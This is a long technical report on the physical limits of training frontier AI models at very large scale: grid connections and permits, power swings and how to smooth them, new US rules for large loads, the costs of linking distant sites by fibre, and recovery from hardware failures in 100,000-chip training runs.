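A gas plant needs an air-pollution permit, a campus needs planning consent, and a power line needs rights over every property it crosses. Opponents can challenge each of these. The NAACP, a US civil-rights organisation, is suing xAI over the gas turbines at its Memphis site, and the court has refused to dismiss the case. Such a lawsuit could delay on-site generation, whose main advantage is speed.

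Higher electricity bills give people who live far from a site a reason to object. Anthropic says datacentres raise prices because utilities spread the cost of new lines and substations across their customers, and because new demand pushes up the market price of power. A report by Virginia's legislature, cited by Newkirk and colleagues, found that datacentre growth could cost a typical household $37 more per month. Anthropic has promised to cover the price increases that its own datacentres cause, and OpenAI and Microsoft have made similar commitments. In February 2026, New York senators introduced a bill to temporarily halt new datacentre permits in the state (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

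### Cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A Vera Rubin rack consumes 190–230 kW, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), slightly more than the range Chu and colleagues gave. Air can't carry that much heat out of one rack, so operators pipe liquid to the chips and then release the heat outdoors. In cold regions the outside air provides most of the cooling, while hot and humid places need chillers, which use a lot of electricity.

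Cooling takes power away from the chips, though it doesn't cap the size of a site in the way a transmission line does. If overheads bring a site's total power use to 1.2 times that of its computing equipment, a 1 GW connection leaves 833 MW for the equipment. At 1.4 times, it leaves 714 MW, so the more efficient site can run 17% more chips.

A site must secure enough power for the hottest hours of the year. Newkirk and colleagues model 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, which draw 91 MW on average and 106 MW at most. They size the power supply at 131 MW to allow for cooling in the hottest hours and a 5% margin. Much of this capacity is unused for most of the year.

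### Why power draw swings during training

Even a site with enough power may draw it too unevenly for the grid to accept. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the problem with measurements from large training runs. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, but its power can fall almost to the idle level while it waits for the gradient exchange at the end of a step or while the system saves a copy of the model.

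In a synchronised training run, all the chips pause together to exchange data, whereas the power demands of the thousands of unrelated jobs in an ordinary datacentre rise and fall at different times and roughly cancel out. Suppose accelerators account for 40% of a 1 GW site's power and their draw falls to a quarter of its peak during each exchange. The site's demand would then drop by 300 MW and rise again at every step. Meta had already reported difficulties with power fluctuations on a cluster of 24,000 H100s with 30 MW of IT power (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025).

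Grid operators object partly because a site's demand can change so quickly. Power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, and when demand suddenly falls, the surplus energy has nowhere to go. Utilities may therefore limit how many megawatts per second a customer can add or drop, and how much its demand can fluctuate from moment to moment.

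Regular swings in power are also dangerous because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, at which small repeated pushes can build up into large movements. A training step that takes five seconds repeats at 0.2 Hz (cycles per second), and Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation in their measurements between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Long transmission lines between regions resonate below 1 Hz, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 Hz. The shafts of large turbines resonate from about 7 Hz upwards, where prolonged vibration can crack the metal. The main rhythm of training is therefore closer to the frequencies of lines and groups of generators than to those of shafts, although abrupt changes in power also contain weaker, faster components.

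In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations on the grid that stopped only when its operators took it out of service. The disturbance at the plant was about 200 MW, less than the 300 MW in the example above. It caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a much larger load could.

### How operators smooth the swings

Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three remedies.

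| Remedy | How it works | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Filler work in software | GPUs multiply meaningless matrices whenever the real work pauses | Slows training by up to 5%, wastes energy and occupies other processors |
| Smoothing built into the GPU | The chip limits how fast its power changes and stays above a set minimum | Used 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power |
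| Energy storage in each rack | Batteries or capacitors charge during pauses and discharge during calculation | Wastes little energy but needs extra hardware; too expensive to size for the start and end of a run |

The first two remedies raise the low points without raising the peaks. They add to the electricity bill but don't reduce the number of chips a connection can support. Storage can increase that number because it lowers the peaks.

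A utility with strict limits may still reject the smoothed load. The GB200's smoothing feature can keep power above a set floor, but that floor can be no higher than 90% of the chip's rating. Brief spikes still reach 110%, so demand can vary by 20% of the rating. For a 100 MW job that is 20 MW, twice what a 10 MW limit would allow. Choukse and colleagues recommend using energy storage in the racks to absorb the regular swings and GPU controls to make the job start and stop gradually.

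Operators disagree about how long the built-in feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at only one to two years, depending on use, and Oracle wrote its own filler software instead. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) also describes choosing software that runs all the time.

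Smoothing out swings in power demand is more urgent at sites with private power plants, because a few generators have to absorb swings that a large grid would dilute. Power Magazine reports that changes in computing load often cause metal fatigue in the turbines of isolated plants, which leads to expensive repairs and unplanned outages. Splitting a synchronised training run between sites doesn't remove the swings, and if the sites share a grid, the swings add up.

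### Room on the grid for customers who accept brief cuts

Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. According to Epoch AI, the Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland has about 800 MW of spare capacity and each year generates only 2% of the electricity it could.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new demand could fit into this unused capacity. They took several years of hourly demand for 22 US grid regions and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the region's past seasonal peak, they assumed the new customers would cut their use by the excess. They then increased the load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new customers would otherwise use. With cuts of 0.25%, the regions could together take 76 GW of new demand. Cutting 0.25% is equivalent to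 switching off completely for 22 hours a year, though most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

The estimate treats each region's power as a single pool and doesn't test whether the lines could deliver it to a particular campus, so it doesn't show that any one place could power a 5 GW site. Epoch AI's search for suitable gas plants found between 300 and 800 MW of spare capacity at each of the 23 locations it selected.

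At Colossus 2's cost, each hour of complete shutdown wastes about $820,000 of equipment time. Shutting down for 22 hours therefore wastes $18 million, compared with $600 million for a month's delay. AI companies object that idle chips are expensive, and this objection is stronger if power cuts come often or with little warning. A shutdown at one campus can also stall a training run synchronised across several, wasting chip time at all of them. A site with its own generators can keep running through the cuts, so the generators remain useful after the grid connection arrives.

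Datacentres can also use less power without stopping. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a trial with the software company Emerald AI and the British grid company National Grid, in which computers used less power at peak times while high-priority jobs continued. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result.

### New rules for large loads

US regulators are moving to make service with brief power cuts a standard option. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. FERC asked for faster studies, clearer cost allocation, new services for flexible loads, and better arrangements for customers next door to power plants. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested counting any new commercial or industrial site with a peak of 50 MW or more as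 a large load, which would include every site being considered for frontier training. The orders didn't change any operator's rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes.

PJM had also drawn up its own plan to cut power to large customers that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

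All six operators filed new proposals in mid-November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Gayed says this would halve the current time. Customers who take PJM's faster services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of an instruction. One failure would suspend a customer's service for 120 days, longer than many frontier training runs, and a second would end it.

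Four grid operators propose to cut power to flexible customers automatically when the price of electricity reaches a set level. Gayed lists this level as $25 per megawatt-hour in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central US, $100 in the Midcontinent operator's region (MISO), $200 in New York and $250 in New England. The equipment at Colossus 2 costs $620–720 per megawatt-hour, far more than any of these prices, so a developer would usually prefer to pay the higher electricity price and keep running. A low trigger could also cause many more than 22 hours of cuts a year, in which case the low cost estimate above would no longer apply.

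Other proposals deal with speculative requests and customers who leave. MISO would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 to apply and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build. SPP would limit the upgrade costs it spreads across the region to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit would apply to any project above 50 MW, so a 1 GW customer would get no more regional help than a 50 MW one.

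FERC has not yet ruled on the November proposals, and some large customers oppose them. Miller, who directs transmission policy for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that PJM's joint review would slow connections for both power plants and customers. Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority, and state law already requires large loads to reduce their use in emergencies, according to Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*.

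### The largest sites in late 2026

These obstacles haven't yet stopped the largest sites from growing. Colossus 2 held the record in November 2026 with 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI's Abilene campus had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and 824 MW of IT power by the autumn. Epoch expects the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme, including Abilene, to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029, an average of about 1.3 GW each.

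Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the largest site under construction with a detailed outside projection. Epoch AI forecasts that it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would require about 4 GW of facility power with GB200s, or 1.6 to 1.9 GW with Vera Rubin racks. Meta will probably install a mixture that includes newer chips, so the campus may need less than 4 GW. At the recent pace of growth, the record would reach 3.3 GW of IT power by then, or roughly 4 to 4.6 GW of facility power.

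## How much data must distant sites exchange at every step?

A developer who can't get enough power at one site could split a training run across several smaller sites. In ordinary synchronous training, the sites would have to combine their gradients at the end of each step before any could start the next. Whether this is practical depends on how much data the sites must exchange, how far the data travels and how long each step takes.

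### Why data parallelism suits long distances

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, taking about 5 microseconds to cover each kilometre. A message between sites 1,000 km apart therefore takes at least 5 ms, and faster equipment at either end can't shorten that time. The effect on training depends mainly on how often the chips have to wait for a message.

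Tensor parallelism across distant sites would keep chips waiting constantly. Chips that share a layer typically exchange partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers would need 400 exchanges for each portion of the batch. At 1,000 km, travel time alone would add 2 seconds, and the chips could do little in the meantime because the next calculation needs the result. Expert parallelism has a similar problem because it also needs exchanges layer by layer. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) rules out both methods for links between datacentres.

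With data parallelism, the chips need only one exchange per step. Each site first adds up the gradients from all its chips over its fast local network, then sends only the total, which contains one number per model parameter. A site with 100,000 chips therefore sends the same amount of data as a site with 10,000. Sites of different sizes can take different shares of the batch.

Sites can also start exchanging gradients before the backward pass finishes. The pass starts with the model's last layer, so that layer's gradient is ready to send while the chips are still calculating the others.

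### Splitting the layers between sites

Pipeline parallelism can also work over long distances. Its traffic depends on the number of tokens and the model's width (how many numbers represent each token between layers), not on the number of parameters, which is an advantage when links are slow. Chen and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, simulated training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model across two datacentres. With a link of 4 GB per second, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. Llama's gradient takes up about 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so sending it once over that link would take more than three minutes. Beyond 1,024 GB per second, where the same transfer takes less than a second, the difference between the methods was negligible.

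The disadvantage is that a site sits idle while it waits for results from its neighbour, and a late result can delay the portions of the batch behind it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested a remedy on 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, spread over three datacentres and joined over 120 km by links with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. They kept tensor parallelism inside each eight-chip server and sent only pipeline traffic between datacentres. Their software starts extra forward passes early in each step so that chips have work to do while they wait, but this uses more memory.

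Compared with a standard schedule, GeoPipe cut the idle share of chip time by up to 78.91% and the time per step by about 9.1%. These figures imply that the chips were idle for about 11% of each step under the standard schedule and 2% under GeoPipe. The test shows that the method works on real equipment over 120 km, but Dai and colleagues didn't compare it with data parallelism, and 64 chips produce very little traffic by frontier standards.

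### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a data-parallel run would need at a much larger scale. Its hypothetical 10 GW cluster contains 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips. The racks are spread over 23 sites next to underused gas plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the sites.

The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁵), or about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, by the formula given earlier. The cluster can do this in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI treats the whole run as pretraining, the hardest case, although a real developer would probably spend much of the compute on reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data.

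The number of exchanges depends on the batch size. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model. Averaging over four times as many tokens halves the random error, so a larger batch lets the developer train the model in fewer steps. Beyond the critical batch size, the error is already so small that adding more tokens to each batch barely reduces the number of steps.

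Work by Bergsma and colleagues in 2025 suggests that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 1.1 billion tokens for its run. At that batch size, training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each step can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants the exchange to add no more than 5% to that, or about 240 ms.

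### How a ring adds up the gradients

If the sites sent their gradients to a central hub, the hub would have to receive 22 full gradients at every step. A ring all-reduce spreads the work evenly among the sites. Suppose three sites are joined in a ring, and each has a gradient of three numbers.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Site B | 4 | 0 | 3 |
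| Site C | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum that every site needs | 9 | 6 | 10 |

Each site sums one column. In the first round, B and C send their first numbers to A, which adds 2 + 4 + 3 to get 9. At the same time, B adds the second numbers to get 6, and C adds the third numbers to get 10. In the second round, each site sends its sum to the other two, so all three have 9, 6 and 10. A has sent B two numbers, its own 5 and then the sum 9. Each link has likewise carried two numbers in each direction, or two-thirds of a gradient.

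On a larger ring, most sites aren't neighbours, so numbers pass from site to site and each site adds its own on the way. Partial sums arrive at the responsible site from both directions, and the finished sum travels back out the same way. With M sites, this takes M − 1 rounds, and

**data per link, in each direction = gradient size × (M − 1) ÷ M**

With 23 sites, each link carries 22/23 of a gradient, so adding more sites hardly increases the load on any one link. But each added site lengthens the ring, so the data takes longer to travel around it.

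### How long the exchange takes

Epoch AI's design stores each number in the gradient in 16 bits. The exchange time has two parts:

- **Sending the data:** 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits (1 petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Over a link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), this takes about 190 ms.
- **Travel:** 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per kilometre = 24 ms. Switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 ms.

The total is about 216 ms, or 4.5% of a 4.8-second step. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, the 100-day run would take only four or five days longer. The sites could send most of the gradient during the backward pass, so the delay should be smaller.

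A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, which carries 200 terabits per second (Tbps). At MAREA's speed, the exchange would take 5.8 seconds, longer than the step itself. But AI companies are already building links larger than 6 Pbps over shorter distances. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16–48 Pbps between pairs of regions in its largest clusters. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) reports that the company's first fibre links for AI are short enough to need no amplifiers along the way, which means less than about 150 km. The sites in Epoch AI's ring are farther apart, with an average of 209 km between neighbours.

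The servers can also supply data fast enough. The smallest site in the design, with 300 MW, has about 1,530 racks whose external network ports total 44 Pbps. Its two long-distance links need 12 Pbps.

Pipeline parallelism would save less here than in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. If the 72-trillion-parameter model were as wide as Llama 3 405B, with 16,384 numbers per token, a batch of 1.1 billion tokens would send about 0.29 petabits across each boundary in the forward pass and the same amount in the backward pass. That is a quarter of the data-parallel traffic. A model that large would probably be wider, and a width of about 65,000 would remove the saving.

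### Smaller batches, larger models and faster chips

The 4.5% figure depends on a model and a batch far larger than any developer has publicly described. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 6 Pbps links. Its last column gives the results if none of the data exchange overlaps with computation.

| Change to the design | Time per step | Exchange | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 216 ms | 4.5% |
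| Batch of 500 million tokens | 2.2 s | 216 ms | 10% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 s | 216 ms | 79% |
| Half the total parameters, same active parameters | 4.8 s | 120 ms | 2.5% |
| Twice the total parameters, same active parameters | 4.8 s | 408 ms | 8.6% |
| Four times the model, a quarter of the data | 9.5 s | 792 ms | 8.3% |
| Chips four times as fast, same run in 25 days | 1.2 s | 216 ms | 18% |

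Batch size matters most. A smaller batch means more steps, and each step needs a full exchange of the gradient, however few tokens the batch contains. With DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, the 100-day run would take up to 179 days. More bandwidth would help only partly, because the data would take 24 ms to travel even if bandwidth were unlimited. Keeping that delay to 5% of the step time requires a step of at least 0.48 seconds, or a batch of about 110 million tokens.

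Epoch AI's batch is 17 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's, and nobody has published a frontier training run that tests the square-root rule at 2,000 trillion tokens. If the critical batch size were 250 million tokens, the added time would be 20%. Overlapping communication with the backward pass would recover some of that time, but the early layers' gradients are ready only when the pass ends.

Making a model four times as large quadruples the gradient that sites must send at each step, but only about doubles the time this adds to training. With the same total computing, the larger model sees a quarter as many tokens and its critical batch size halves, so each step takes twice as long. Very sparse mixture-of-experts models are harder to spread between sites, because every expert adds to the gradient while only the active ones add to the computation.

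If a developer used the faster chips in Vera Rubin racks to finish the same run sooner, the links between sites would need more bandwidth, because each exchange would have to finish in less time. Developers could send less data by using 8-bit numbers for the gradients. They could also exchange gradients less often, but that changes the training method itself.

### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that its network would cost $410 million, adding less than 0.2% to the roughly $240 billion cost of the buildings and racks. The network estimate includes laying the fibre underground, the fibre itself and the switches at each site, but leaves out an expensive component.

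A long-distance link needs a transceiver at each end of every channel to turn electrical signals into light and back. Inside a campus, these can be fairly simple. Meta uses one type for distances up to 3 km and another for up to 10 km, both with a separate fibre for every channel. Beyond 10 km, it uses *coherent* transceivers, which encode more data in each light wave and can reach much farther. Meta combines 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, each at a different wavelength, on one pair of fibres. That gives 51.2 terabits per second per pair, the same capacity Epoch AI assumes.

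A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 of these channels and therefore 15,000 transceivers, so the ring's 23 links need 345,000. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecasts sales of more than 200,000 such transceivers for more than $1 billion, or about $5,000 each. At that price, the ring's transceivers would cost $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's estimate for the entire network.

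Epoch AI's cost estimate for the amplifiers also looks too low. Light fades as it travels, so operators boost it every 80–100 km, which means 48 to 60 amplifier sites around the ring. Epoch AI leaves these out of its total but expects them to add only $2.4–4.8 million, or $40,000–100,000 per site. Each site would have to amplify about 120 fibre pairs, so the budget is less than $1,000 per pair, including the building. Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025) describes amplifier sites as remote buildings with cooling, batteries and backup generators, and gives an example with 24 equipment racks. Racks that once drew 600–800 W now draw 2–4 kW. Meta gives no price, so the calculation below uses a deliberately high $20 million per site.

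Epoch AI's estimate needs two smaller corrections. The Fiber Broadband Association reports that the median cost of laying fibre underground rose to $18.00 per foot in 2025, above the $16.25 Epoch AI used. Epoch AI also counts only enough switches to connect to the long-distance fibre, but those switches need ports for the local network too, so a site needs about twice as many.

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate | Recalculated |
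|---|---|---|
| Laying fibre | $260 million | $280 million |
| Fibre cable | $30 million | $30 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $230 million |
| Transceivers | Not included | $1,730 million |
| Amplifier sites | Not in the total ($2–5 million) | Up to $1,200 million |
| **Total** | **$410 million** | **Up to $3,470 million** |

The corrected estimate of the network's cost is up to eight times Epoch AI's, but still only 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and racks. The network would add nearly 4% to the $90 billion cost of the buildings alone, so Epoch AI's narrower claim that it would add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the datacentres no longer holds.

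The broader conclusion that the network costs little compared with the cluster it connects still holds by a wide margin. Switches designed for long distances may cost several times as much as those in Epoch AI's estimate, but even at five times the price they would add less than $1 billion to the corrected total. Quadrupling the bandwidth to 24 Pbps would cut the time for each exchange from 216 to 72 ms and raise the cost of transceivers to about $7 billion, or 3% of the cost of the buildings and racks.

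The transceivers' power use is an even smaller concern. Meta reports that each one adds 10–15 W, so 345,000 of them would draw about 5 MW of the cluster's 10,000 MW.

### Whether the equipment is available

Supply is a more immediate problem than cost. The ring needs 70% more transceivers than the 200,000 that Cignal AI forecast worldwide for 2026. They would cost $1.7 billion, as much as cloud and colocation companies spent on all coherent plug-in transceivers in 2025, according to Cignal AI's *WDM Pluggable Optics Revenue to Reach $7.5 Billion by 2030* (2026). Cignal AI expects sales of 800ZR+, the longer-range version of the 800-gigabit transceiver, to rise from roughly $100 million in 2025 to nearly $1 billion in 2026 as cloud companies connect AI sites.

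Meta is the largest early customer, and Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports that manufacturers are racing to fill its orders. The signal-processing chips in these transceivers can take more than nine months to arrive, partly because chip factories often prioritise AI accelerators, according to Lightwave's *Keeping up with production*, an article by a marketing executive at Nokia, which sells optical equipment. The lasers are also in short supply. Ciena, another maker of optical equipment, told investors that it was "essentially sold out" for the first quarter of 2026 and that three of the largest cloud companies had chosen it to connect sites for training (Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar*).

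A 10 GW cluster would take years to build, so its developer could order transceivers early. Cignal AI expects shipments of 800-gigabit coherent transceivers to grow by an average of 145% per year from 2025 to 2029. If 200,000 ship in 2026, about 490,000 would ship in 2027 at that rate. The next generation carries 1,600 gigabits per second and would halve the number needed.

The fibre may take longer to install. Meta says it usually has to lay new fibre underground because existing routes don't have enough. A single pair of its AI sites needs twice the capacity of the global network that Meta had built over ten years. For links longer than 150 km, Meta would also need land, permits and time to build large amplifier buildings.

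### Why one simulation found enormous slowdowns

A simulation seems to contradict Epoch AI's conclusion. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) modelled data-parallel training across two sites 0.3 to 1,000 km apart, with up to 8,192 chips in total. It used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and measured how much of the communication could happen while the chips were calculating.

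When sites were less than 10 km apart, the chips could exchange almost all of the data while they were still calculating. At 1,000 km, the larger model took about 26 times as long to train on H100s as it did at 0.3 km. On older A100s it took about 4 times as long, because slower chips spend more time calculating, which leaves more time for data to travel. In a smaller test with 256 chips, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap between calculation and data exchange by at most 0.66%, which suggests that travel time was the main problem.

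Papavasileiou and colleagues also tested hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air instead of glass, so the light travels about 50% faster. At 1,000 km, this reduced the H100 slowdown from 26 times to 17. It improved overlap by up to 25%, with the largest gains between 10 and 100 km. All the researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fibre.

Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI comes from message size. The simulation exchanges gradients layer by layer, and messages in this field are typically 1–100 MB. At the simulated 100 GB per second, a 100 MB message takes 1 ms to send and another 5 ms to travel 1,000 km, and every exchange repeats that travel delay. In Epoch AI's ring, each round sends about 50 terabits over a link, which takes more than 8 ms, while the trip to the next site takes only 1 ms. The AI models considered also differ in size by a factor of about 400, and the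 simulation assumes that chips calculate at their theoretical peak speed, which leaves less computing time to overlap with communication.

The exact slowdown figures may be unreliable. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so with a 26-fold slowdown it would take roughly twice as long as an A100 with a 4-fold slowdown. But a faster chip on the same network shouldn't finish later, and Papavasileiou and colleagues themselves write that H100 clusters still complete each step sooner. The general lesson is still sound. Software that sends many small messages and waits for each one will perform badly over long distances, so engineers have to group gradients into large messages and keep many of them in transit at once. Nvidia's test of training across 1,000 km, described later, is better evidence that this can work.

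In Epoch AI's design, hollow-core fibre would cut travel time from 24 to 16 ms and the whole exchange from 216 to 208 ms. It would matter more with small batches, where travel time sets the limit.

### Lost data and congested links

Equipment makers call the networks between sites *scale-across* networks, to distinguish them from the links within a rack (scale-up) and between racks (scale-out). These networks need longer-range optics and different ways to deal with congestion.

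Training clusters usually move data with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine writes straight into another's memory without involving its main processor. RDMA is fast, but it works well only if the network loses almost no packets, the small units of data it carries. When packets arrive at a switch faster than it can send them on, its buffer, a temporary store, fills up and the switch drops packets.

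Datacentres often prevent packet loss with priority flow control, in which a switch whose buffer is filling signals its neighbour to pause. The neighbour keeps sending until the signal arrives, so the switch needs room for all the data that arrives during a full round trip. For an 800-gigabit channel, that is about 0.1 MB over 100 metres and about 210 MB over the 209 km between sites in Epoch AI's ring. Meta therefore uses deep-buffer switches for its long links and keeps its ordinary switches, which have small buffers, close to the chips.

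GeoPipe's network used the same method. Dai and colleagues cut the speed of one switch port from 400 to 200 gigabits per second during a transfer. With flow control on, data kept flowing steadily and the machines resent no packets.

Transmission errors can damage packets even when there is no congestion. Epoch AI assumes at most one wrong bit in 10¹⁵, which implies about one damaged packet per link in every exchange. It leaves resent packets out of its total because each one would add only about a millisecond. The ring has 46 one-way links, so the sites would have to resend about 50 packets per exchange, though mostly at the same time. If a resend delayed each of the 22 rounds by 2 ms, the exchange would take 260 ms and add 5.5% to each step, slightly above Epoch AI's target.

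Uneven use of the links can cause longer delays. Two sites may have many parallel routes between them, and switches usually choose a route for each stream of data using a number computed from its address details. This spreads thousands of small, unrelated streams fairly evenly, but a gradient exchange consists of a few enormous streams that all start together. If switches assign four equal streams to four routes at random, the chance that each stream gets its own route is only 9%. Otherwise, at least two streams share a route and take at least twice as long, while another route is unused and all the sites wait.

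Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, propose a small change that makes streams between the same two chips more likely to take different routes. They assign each stream a port number from a separate range, and switches use that number to help choose a route. Their method works with existing switches, but they developed it on a software emulation of two datacentres, not on a real long-distance network. Meta's routing software instead sends more traffic along routes with more capacity.

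The network must also react quickly when a route fails. If one amplifier site fails, so does the whole route between two cities. Traditional routing software can take several seconds to notice a failure and find another path. In Epoch AI's design, that delay could leave 3.7 million chips idle for a whole training step. Inam and colleagues use a protocol that detects broken links within milliseconds, and Meta installs optical switches that move the light to a backup fibre.

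## How does a run of 100,000 chips survive constant hardware failures?

Chips and servers fail too, and in synchronous training one failure stops every chip, because the all-reduce can't finish without the missing gradient. This happens even if all the chips are in one building. If chips fail independently of one another:

**time between failures in a run = time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips**

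When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. That is one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, so a single chip would cause one about every six years. A run on 100,000 equally reliable chips would stop about every 30 minutes.

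Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the optimiser's records. When a chip fails, they replace the faulty machine, every chip loads the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the steps since then. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes how this works at Meta, estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover. With a 10-minute recovery, 8 of every 18 minutes are left for training, an effective training time of 44%, so a run that would take 100 days without failures would take 227.

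For a run of 100,000 chips, a failure every 18 minutes is one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The table uses that rate and a 10-minute recovery time for every size, although smaller runs recover faster.

| Chips in the run | Time between failures | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 6% |
| 32,000 | 56 minutes | 18% |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 56% |
| 180,000 | 10 minutes | 100% |

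The 44% figure for effective training time leaves out the work that a run has to repeat after a failure. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) models a Meta cluster that saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds. At that interval, the run loses about two minutes of work per failure on average, and repeating that work would reduce effective training time from 44% to 33%.

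### What breaks

Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 interruptions on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside each GPU's processor, was the largest single cause, at 23%. Devices on the connections inside servers caused 18%, and faulty GPU arithmetic, once the main problem, caused only 7%.

The hardest faults to find are in machines that keep running but calculate wrong numbers. Numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than ten million. Such a fault can spread because the all-reduce adds the bad gradient to the total that every copy of the model uses.

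When a job hangs, thousands of chips may be waiting for one another, so the machine that caused the problem is hard to identify. Meta's diagnostic software finds which chips are waiting for which and traces the chain back to its source. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures on jobs of several hundred GPUs, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time and otherwise produced a short list that included it.

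### Why a restart takes ten minutes

Finding replacement chips can take up to five minutes if the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a new set. Keeping a few spare machines ready avoids most of this delay.

The chips then have to re-establish their network connections, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to load data and compile code. Salpekar and colleagues could not repeat the largest tests, so their timings include some random variation.

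Larger runs fail more often and take longer to recover from each failure. Meta's 32,000-GPU job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training with ordinary restarts.

### How the other chips keep training

Meta's remedy, called Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), uses the fact that data parallelism already keeps several copies of the model. Each copy, or replica, occupies thousands of GPUs in one building. A failure takes only one replica out of the run:

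1. **Detect the failure.** If a replica stops responding for 60 seconds, the others treat it as failed.
2. **Finish or repeat the step.** The failure may have interrupted the gradient exchange. Within each surviving replica, a lead GPU checks whether all the others have the complete result. If they do, the replica updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradients and tries again.
3. **Continue without the failed replica.** The survivors form a new all-reduce ring and keep training, while the failed replica gets a replacement machine and restarts.
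4. **Copy the current model.** Suppose the failed replica stopped at step 96 and the others are about to start step 100. It copies their parameters and optimiser records as they stood after step 99, while the others calculate step 100.
5. **Send a zero gradient.** The returning replica has done no work for step 100, so it contributes zero to the all-reduce. If the other replicas' gradients for one parameter are 2, 4 and 3, all four replicas receive 2 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 9. They started the step with the same parameters and now make the same update, so they are identical again and can train step 101 together.

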